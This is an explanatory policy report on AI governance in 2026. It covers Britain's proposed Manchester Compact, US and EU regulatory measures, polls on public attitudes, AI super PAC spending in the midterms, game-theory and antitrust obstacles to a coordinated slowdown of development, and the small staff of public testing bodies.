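Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in 2026, has made AI his main international cause. "We've all heard the warnings – which we must heed", he told the UN General Assembly in September, the Otago Daily Times reported in *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. His office said Britain expected developers to give it "full and total visibility" of new frontier models. Conner's question about whether the American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments therefore matters a good deal to Britain.

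On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly
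- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the wrong hands

Burnham drew on warnings from the country's AI Security Institute and asked it to publish its briefing letter to him. He had also just spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. But he was speaking after an attack on the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. He thought AI tools had probably made the attack possible, though the investigation was still under way.

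The compact is still a proposal and has no text yet. A minister, Chris Elmore, told Parliament on 27 November that Britain would set out its priorities in full only after the G20 summit in Miami. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September. His Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is aimed more at the likely victims of an attack than at the companies that build the models.

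This order makes sense for Britain because a national law might drive developers elsewhere. But Burnham's plan needs the agreement of a group that includes the United States, where Trump opposes any robust regulation.

### What prompted each measure

| Date in 2026 | Action | What came before it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US order on early access to models | A demonstrated ability: Mythos's skill at hacking | No, by its own terms |
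| 12 June | US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A demonstrated weakness: the way around Fable 5's safeguards | Yes, Anthropic |
| 26 June | Limits on GPT-5.6 | No public reason; two weeks after the order to Anthropic | Formally no, but OpenAI complied |
| 2 August | EU powers to inspect, restrict and fine | A law proposed in 2021 and extended in 2023 | Yes, developers that sell in the EU |
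| Early August | US testing framework | The June order | Formally no |
| 23 September | UN Security Council meeting | Warnings and the summer's incidents | No |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | A month of public alarm | No |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Warnings and the summer's incidents | No |
| 23 November | Guterres's one-year call | Warnings | No |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact proposed | Warnings, and an attack on a British ministry | No |
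| As soon as December | Planned EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Incidents that both companies disclosed | They could lead to fines |

No binding measure on this list followed from a warning alone. Officials took binding action after someone showed them a specific weakness, and the EU's powers come from a law that legislators had mostly written before the 2026 warnings. Warnings about extinction or runaway AI led to meetings, declarations and promises of more talks.

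Warnings and demonstrations are hard to separate, though. When Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, it gave both a warning and evidence for it. Together, these moved a White House that had argued against regulation for more than a year. The list also has only two binding measures, too few to prove a rule, and the order of events doesn't establish what officials were thinking.

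The three tests of open weighing separate these responses more clearly than the question of whether governments acted.

| Response | Are the relevant facts public? | Do outsiders have a say? | Can it change what a developer does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order and testing framework | Almost none | Only the companies that officials invite | Yes, and it has |
| EU AI Act | The rules are; most of what developers submit is not | Yes, through elected legislators and about a thousand contributors to the code of practice | Yes, but the Commission has not yet used its new powers to fine or restrict |
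| Security Council meeting | Yes | A few experts and company heads | No |
| Paris Call | The promises are | The companies and governments that signed | Only if the companies choose |

Europe comes closest to passing all three. The US government had the most effect on developers in 2026, through the least open process on the list. Voters can't hold officials to account for reviews when they don't know which models the officials reviewed or what they found. That weakens the case a supporter of the administration could make, that Americans elected the president to make such decisions and had another chance to judge his party in November.

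### What would show that governments are weighing the risks

The simplest way for the American government to show its intentions would be to publish its review criteria, including the definition of a covered model, the time limit for a review, the possible outcomes and the way a company can appeal. It could still keep its hacking tests classified. De Mooy similarly asks for published thresholds, fixed timelines, clear outcomes and accountability. A court could still force the release of some documents if Protect Democracy pursues its case, but voluntary publication would be better evidence of what the administration intends.

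A refused release would be stronger evidence that the reviews are more than a formality, especially if the company was on good terms with the government. Approvals alone don't show whether a reviewer is careful or approves everything. The FDA's decisions are credible partly because companies know it sometimes refuses approval and explains why. The Fable 5 order doesn't meet that standard because it came after the release and ended on privately negotiated terms. A year without refusals wouldn't prove that the reviews were a formality, since developers might fix problems during the 30 days. Officials should therefore also report how many models they examined and how many changed as a result.

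Congress could require this. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto. Members have introduced several bills that address parts of the problem, including one that would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents. Such a law would also give the power a firmer legal basis than an export rule that officials wrote for other purposes.

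In Europe, the first real test is how the Commission treats Anthropic and OpenAI. A fine, or an order to change how they test models, would show that the AI Act has force. A published decision to clear them would also count as weighing the risk, if the Commission gave its evidence. If it drops the cases because the research exemption applies, the problem will be the law itself, and European legislators will have to decide whether a company's most dangerous experiments should remain exempt.

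## What the public thinks, and what companies spent on politics

Americans voted in midterm elections on 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew wide public attention to the risks of AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and super PACs that favour faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories, as Chow reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). But very few people voted mainly on AI. Between elections, people outside the companies and governments have had only opinion polls and a few small consultations, most of them run by the developers, to make their views known.

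### What people think of AI

Most Americans expect AI to do society more harm than good. The table combines polls reported by Fox News, Newsmax (*Poll*, 2026) and The Pulse of NH (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*) with an exit poll from a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit carried.

| Pollster and date in 2026 | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
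| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 60% too quickly, 6% too slowly |
| NBC News, 27 February – 3 March | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits, or the reverse? | 57% risks, 34% benefits |
| Fox News, 28 February – 2 March | 1,004 registered voters | How concerned are you that AI will eventually take control of humans? | 52% extremely or very, 47% not very or not at all |
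| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Adults on Ipsos's standing panel | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Midterm voters | Will AI do more to harm society or to help it? | Two-thirds harm |

The October respondents were more positive about AI's effect on their own lives, with 50 per cent calling it good and 49 per cent bad. So some people who like using AI still dislike its effect on everyone else. A developer surveying its own users could easily miss this.

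The same poll asked which dangers were a "high risk". Seventy-three per cent named AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent the loss of many jobs and 33 per cent human extinction. The pollsters didn't attach a number to "high risk", so a person who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might reasonably call it one. These answers show which dangers worry people most, but they can't be compared with the experts' percentages.

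It is harder to tell what people want done. In Fox's January poll, 63 per cent had little or no faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. When NBC asked which party would handle AI better, 20 per cent chose the Republicans, 19 per cent the Democrats, and 33 per cent said neither was doing a good job. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reported that in July, 51 per cent of the 3,554 adults surveyed agreed with neither party on AI policy. None of the questions in the table asks people to choose between a licence, a pause and leaving the industry alone, so the polls are good evidence that people are uneasy but weak evidence that they support any particular law. They also cover only Americans, although Bengio's argument about consent concerns people everywhere.

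### How much AI counted in November

When pollsters ask voters to pick one issue, AI ranks near the bottom. In May, 1 per cent of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts said AI should be Congress's top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last, also with 1 per cent, as Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

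More people call AI important when they can choose several issues. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,917 registered voters from 28 September to 4 October, and 44 per cent called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, according to Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*. In another pre-election poll, about four in ten voters said Congress should make new AI laws a high priority, and eight in ten said the same of living costs, according to the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. A voter can want a law on AI and still vote on living costs.

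The exit polls are weaker evidence of public opinion on AI than their number suggests. The four big television networks, the Associated Press and Fox News had agreed to share one survey of voters, according to *2026 United States elections*, so their matching results are a single finding. Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists the shares CNN published for voters' top issue, which run from 39 per cent for the economy down to 3 per cent for crime. They add up to 100 without AI, which was apparently not one of the options.

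The exit poll did include questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Twenty-three per cent of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33 per cent a major factor, and 76 per cent would oppose a new one in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

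These local votes were the clearest case in 2026 of the public making a binding decision about the AI industry, but they concerned land, water and electricity. In August, researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and asked opponents for their reasons. Twenty-eight per cent of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI and its makers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A company refused by one town can still build elsewhere and train the same model.

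It is also unclear whether data centres decided many races. The August researchers found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to back Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. But CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre near them and still voted Republican. Politicians did become more nervous. In a spring survey, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). By early October, 61 per cent of voters told Pew that they disliked officials who supported data centres in their area, according to *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026).

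### Asking the public directly

A consultation can go further than a poll, because people learn about a subject and argue before they answer. Three developers have tried it.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. They picked people to match the adult population by age, sex, income and region. Participants voted online on proposed principles and added more than 1,000 of their own. About half of the resulting list overlapped with the one Anthropic already used. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people, and a test model trained on it showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own list, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

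OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In August 2025 it published a study in which about 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contentious questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement, changed some passages where the two differed and rejected other changes.

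Meta's forum on chatbots, held with Stanford University in October 2023, involved the most discussion. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They answered the same set of questions before and after. Most thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to use a person's past conversations as long as the person knew. Meta was not required to follow the results.

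Anthropic and OpenAI can each point to a change that came from these exercises. But all three companies chose the subject, which was how a chatbot should behave. They didn't ask whether to train a more powerful one, how fast to do it or how much risk to accept. Critics want the public to share in those decisions.

Governments can ask the public broader questions, but they too can ask late. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. They gave their conclusions to the Belgian government, which held the rotating presidency of the EU's council of ministers at the time. Negotiators had already settled the substance of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not have changed it.

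### Two networks and a primary in Manhattan

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its side argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. Its leaders are former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican.

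Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money doesn't go to elections. Even with that condition, a group that receives money for policy work can put more of its other donations into campaigns.

The table draws on Bloomberg's account and on Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

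| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Amodei and other people worried about AI safety |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| The Bores primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
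| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI models. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and the winner was almost certain to reach Congress. Leading the Future, a group backed by AI industry donors, worked to defeat him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

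The victory also lost them support. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Sledge calculated that by late October the networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's allies then made one large outlay, $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

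Public First also lost the race it spent the most on, but some of the candidates it backed will matter in Congress. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law.

### Why the totals differ

Journalists have published very different totals for this spending, mostly because they counted different things. The TechCrunch figure comes from a summary in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

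| Source | Amount | Whose spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | About $117 million, adding its two figures | Both networks | All their midterm spending; Public First's part is its own figure |
| Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan | $79 million | All AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats |
| The Intercept | $50.7 million | Both networks | Primaries, from federal filings |
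| TechCrunch | $27.38 million | Leading the Future | Primaries |

The two smallest figures are consistent. If Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of the $50.7 million, Public First spent about $23 million on primaries, most of it on Bores. The tracker's total is larger because it includes general election spending and other groups, such as Guardrails Alliance, which also wants stricter rules.

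The tracker doesn't count about $38 million of Bloomberg's total. Some of that went to state races, including over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida. The rest probably covers staff, polling, issue advertising and gifts to other groups, though nobody can confirm Public First's figure without itemised accounts from the group. The totals for Bores also differ slightly. The Intercept counted $21.3 million from both sides, while the figures in the table of networks add up to about $23 million.

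These totals leave out much of the same donors' other political giving. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. That is about as much as both AI networks spent together. Not all of it should be counted as AI money, because the two men also invest in other industries, but a politician who wants their support may not make that distinction.

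### Lobbying against a bill while asking for laws

Companies can't give to federal candidates directly, but they can lobby, and they must report how much they spend on it. In 2025 Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. In 2023 OpenAI had reported $260,000 and Anthropic $280,000. Meta's total covers everything it lobbies on, including children's safety and privacy, so it doesn't show how much Meta spent lobbying on AI. The reports list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on, but not what it asked for.

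OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company whose lobbying conflicted with its general position on regulation. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over dangerous models. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

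OpenAI said that SB 1047, a Californian bill, would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. This position is coherent, and a company can oppose one bill without opposing regulation. Anthropic also criticised the bill's early text and asked for specific changes. After legislators made many of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The following year it endorsed SB 53.

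OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had pressed as hard for a binding federal law. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead. So he had changed his mind about licensing itself, not only about which government should do it. He may have had good reasons, and by the autumn of 2026 he was asking for common standards again. But legislators who had relied on his 2023 testimony would have been working towards a policy he no longer wanted.

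### Whether the money changed anything

Win counts are weak evidence of what the spending achieved, because Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway, while Public First took on harder races. Bores lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much on his side as the other side spent, which weakens what looks like the clearest success for money. Public First's best case is probably Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a primary in March after one of its committees spent more than $1.6 million helping her, though almost anything could have made the difference in a race that close.

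Political spending also doesn't reliably buy agreement. Donalds publicly supported state AI laws after Leading the Future had paid for his advertisements. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". A donor can still gain from access to the politicians it supports, since a few friendly members can often delay or weaken a bill. The $8 million spent against Bores may also have influenced other politicians, because state legislators considering a bill on frontier models now know they could face similar spending.

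The Republican losses were so widespread that AI's part in them is hard to isolate. Trump's approval was at 30 per cent in Pew's autumn survey, and voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, thinks the party's message on AI put voters off and that "beat China" did not appeal to them. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford thinks the executives' own warnings about job losses deepened the public's fears, which would be surprising if the warnings were meant as advertising.

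Better evidence exists, but the networks hold much of it. They presumably polled the districts where they advertised, and polls from before and after the advertisements would show how far opinion moved. Researchers could compare those districts with similar primaries where neither network spent anything. To find out whether donations change laws, researchers would need to record what candidates said about AI before they received money, then see how the winners vote when Congress next considers overriding state laws. If Leading the Future's candidates vote for it no more often than other members who held the same earlier views, the network mostly backed people who already agreed with it. The effect on Bores's former colleagues is harder to measure, but a sharp fall in the number of state bills on frontier models in 2027, especially from legislators in safe seats, would suggest that his defeat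 had frightened them.

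## Why warnings seldom lead to binding rules

Campaign money can't fully explain why governments so rarely turn warnings about AI into binding rules, because the US government answered the warnings of 1964 and 2016 with studies, before AI companies had super PACs. Companies, officials and scholars point to four other obstacles: competition, antitrust law, a lack of information and staff, and weak evidence. All four are real, but some explain much less than the people who cite them suggest.

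### Two companies that would both rather slow down

Suppose that two companies lead the field, and each must decide whether to slow down or go on at full speed. Each scores the possible results from 0 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | B slows down | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes on** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 3 points by slowing too and 4 by going on. If B goes on, A gets nothing by slowing and 1 point by going on. A therefore does better by going on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go on and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI developers. Two chief executives who are not reckless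 and believe every warning they sign could still start training the next model.

Promising to slow down does not remove the incentive to cheat, because A still gains a point by breaking the agreement while B keeps it. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and a cheat who is caught loses 2 points. Cheating then brings A an expected 4 − 2p points, while keeping the agreement brings 3, so A does better by slowing down when p is above one half.

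The same threshold applies if A suspects B of cheating. A then gets 0 by slowing and 1 − 2p by going on, which is negative when p is above one half. If inspectors catch more than half of all cheats, each company does better by slowing down even if it doesn't trust the other.

The size of the penalty matters as much as p, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. Cheating gains a company 1 point, so the agreement holds when the penalty multiplied by p is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4 points, inspectors need to catch only slightly more than one cheat in four. With a penalty below 1 point, the agreement fails even if they catch every cheat. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation of its frontier AI law, which is very little for a developer worth hundreds of billions.

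The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" described much the same trap. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and a lack of "technical and governance tools" for slowing everyone together, according to the full text reprinted by Zvi. In the example, technical tools for checking on companies raise p, and a government can set the penalty. Experts told Nolan that the developers want neutral, government-backed checks that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

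### What the published race models add

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team, and the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The danger rises with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see a rival win, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in deciding the winner.

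"Racing to the Precipice" also found, surprisingly, that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own. A leader that can see a rival close behind can't take much care without risking its lead. This complicates the request for verification, because companies need to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but may race harder if they learn how good its models are. OpenAI's plan to publish perplexity figures would give competitors that information. It would be safer for an inspector to report only whether each company had kept within the limits.

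Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, draws on older game theory to name five conditions that produce this kind of trap:

1. Several players decide independently.
2. Each choice to go on harms the others.
3. Going on pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back.
5. Nobody can easily enforce restraint.

Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five, then compares it with arms control on eight points, including how easily inspectors can verify an agreement, how cheaply newcomers can enter and whether countries have a substitute. Dasdan concludes that countries will find it harder to cooperate on AI than they did on nuclear weapons. The main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons.

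War is an extreme test of restraint, though. No government has authority over both Russia and Ukraine, but the US government could fine both OpenAI and Anthropic. The fifth condition therefore holds between countries, but it holds between companies in the same country only if their government chooses not to act.

Dasdan is probably also too pessimistic about inspection. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to a United Nations (2025) brief on verification, so inspectors would need the cooperation of relatively few companies to track large training runs. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also describes workable ways to check international agreements on AI, and argues that research now would make them cheaper and reduce security concerns later. But he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile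 devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. Counting chips would also miss a company that improved its models through better software.

Companies that face each other repeatedly can also sustain cooperation by punishing cheating themselves. Suppose each slows down until the other cheats, then goes at full speed permanently. A company that cheats gains 1 point once and loses 2 points in every later round. Cheating then benefits only a company that values each round less than a third as much as the one before, so even a fairly impatient company should cooperate.

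Dasdan notes that this works only if the game has no known end and the players can see each other's moves. Neither condition holds in AI, because developers keep their training secret, and the first company whose AI can design its own successors might expect to win for good, so the incentive to cheat could be strongest when the danger is greatest.

### Is the race partly a story?

The scores in the example reflect what each company believes, so different beliefs can change the result. Suppose each company thinks racing ahead alone is worth only 2 points because it might lose control of what it builds, a danger Bengio warned the Security Council about. Each company would then do best to slow down if its rival slows down, even without a penalty. It would still do best to go on if its rival goes on, so each needs confidence that the other will slow down.

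Some critics therefore argue that the people who describe the race are helping to create it. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman and one by Dario Amodei. Altman's is about a thousand words long and reads like a prophecy, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and more hedged. Barkett finds that each presents human-level AI as the next stage of history and its author's company as essential to its going well, so a future in which someone else sets the pace never comes up. Barkett acknowledges that two essays can't show whether readers believed this.

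In 1993, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already pointed to the pressure to be first that Fisher and Severini describe. He named the desire for competitive advantage as one of the forces that would bring about superhuman machines. If enough people accept that the race can't be stopped, they will act in ways that make it unstoppable.

Governments also tell stories about the AI race. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's answer to the September call for a slowdown as "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the same proposal as a way to preserve American dominance. Each government could present a slowdown as helping the other.

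The objection is stronger for countries than for companies. A chief executive who stopped believing in superintelligence would still lose customers to a rival with a better model, as Anthropic did when it held back its first chatbot. Investors would resist too, since Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. It is much less clear what a country would gain from having the best model.

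Slowing American AI development might not give China the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models they exploit would be less capable. It suggests starting with domestic rules and then seeking an international agreement. If this is right, competition with China is a weaker reason to delay rules than the White House believes.

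### What antitrust law forbids

If neither company can slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a promise by rivals to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output, like oil companies agreeing to pump less.

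Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. If the only purpose is to restrict output, the agreement is illegal, and a good motive is very unlikely to change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. Companies are therefore fairly safe doing safety research together while each sets its own timetable, but they take a legal risk if they agree to hold back their models together. According to the same analysis, Amodei's first step, placing outside evaluators inside a company, needs no agreement with rivals. The risk begins with his second step, in which companies would agree on common limits.

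The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court ruled that an industry may not decide for itself that competition is unreasonable. Lawyers suing the AI companies now make much the same argument, that rivals may not decide among themselves that competing is too risky, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

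Four chatbot subscribers filed that suit in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down. That day, Amodei published his essay, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly supported him. The plaintiffs also cite "Pacing the Frontier" as an early sign of the agreement. They argue that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money.

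The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of one, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same month. But even a weak suit can make company lawyers more cautious. Just Security reports that some developers' employees were already citing in-house lawyers' fear of antitrust law as a central reason for not cooperating more. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce that law, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that such fears could prevent joint testing and information sharing even when these would clearly do good.

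### Who wants an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start work. His chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks without an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been talking about different things, since sharing a newly discovered security flaw is probably legal already, but agreeing on when to train the next model may not be.

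By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing AI in 2023, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

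Officials were more open to allowing cooperation without an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that he was thinking of a 2014 policy statement, in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement would be a good template for sharing warnings about a rogue model, but it doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or on release dates.

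In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and many thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that shut out competitors. Another feared that officials who weighed safety against competition would soon weigh every other political goal too. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but bias in favour of big companies is less of a worry because most of the experts opposed exempting them.

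Antitrust law explains why companies haven't made a pact, but it doesn't explain the lack of government rules. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a company that slows down because a law requires it has made no such agreement. Even the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation. One of the Chamber's experts argued that government rules set in advance would be the best policy, because developers' own incentives don't protect the public.

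Antitrust law strengthens the case for public rules because it blocks companies from agreeing on rules among themselves. In June, when Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause development, OpenAI argued that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A developer that still blames antitrust law for the lack of an agreement could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, and a refusal would support its claim.

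### Companies hold the evidence

Officials need to know what the models can do and which precautions work to write a precise rule, and developers hold most of that information. In his November essay, Amodei says this is why Anthropic first asked only for disclosure laws. He argues that legislation written too early would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. Amodei expected the evidence companies disclosed to help legislators write narrower and more effective laws later.

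This is a sensible order, and Anthropic later asked for mandatory tests. But a company that holds the evidence can influence when legislators think they have enough of it. Barkett cites the scholar Thomas Ferretti, who argues that governments have left too much to self-regulation because AI companies have persuaded them that only the companies know enough to govern AI responsibly.

Public bodies that test models are also tiny compared with the companies they examine.

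| Organisation | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10,473 | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | July 2026 |
| European Commission's AI Office | Over 125 | 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | 2025 |

The company figures are LinkedIn counts that Zvi reproduces. They are approximate, since Anthropic gave a total of about 5,300 two months later, and they include salespeople and lawyers. The AI Office also does much besides testing models, including promoting European AI. The public bodies may have grown since 2025, but even if they had tripled, each would have less than a tenth of Anthropic's staff.

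The gap in funding is at least as wide. The British institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, and that September Anthropic raised $13 billion in one funding round, roughly 150 times as much. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, about what IBM spent to build one modest model. Companies can also pay experts far more than governments can.

However, a regulator doesn't need as many people as the industry it regulates. The FDA checks drug trials without repeating them. The American government can also draw on the NSA, which has tens of thousands of employees and already decides which models the June order covers. Legislators can also pay for more inspectors. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing their products, and Congress could charge AI developers in the same way. The shortage of testers limits what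 officials can do this year, but legislators who have left it in place for several years can't use it to justify not acting.

### Acting early or acting late

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review led by Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but good evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early on weak evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm or act too late to prevent it.

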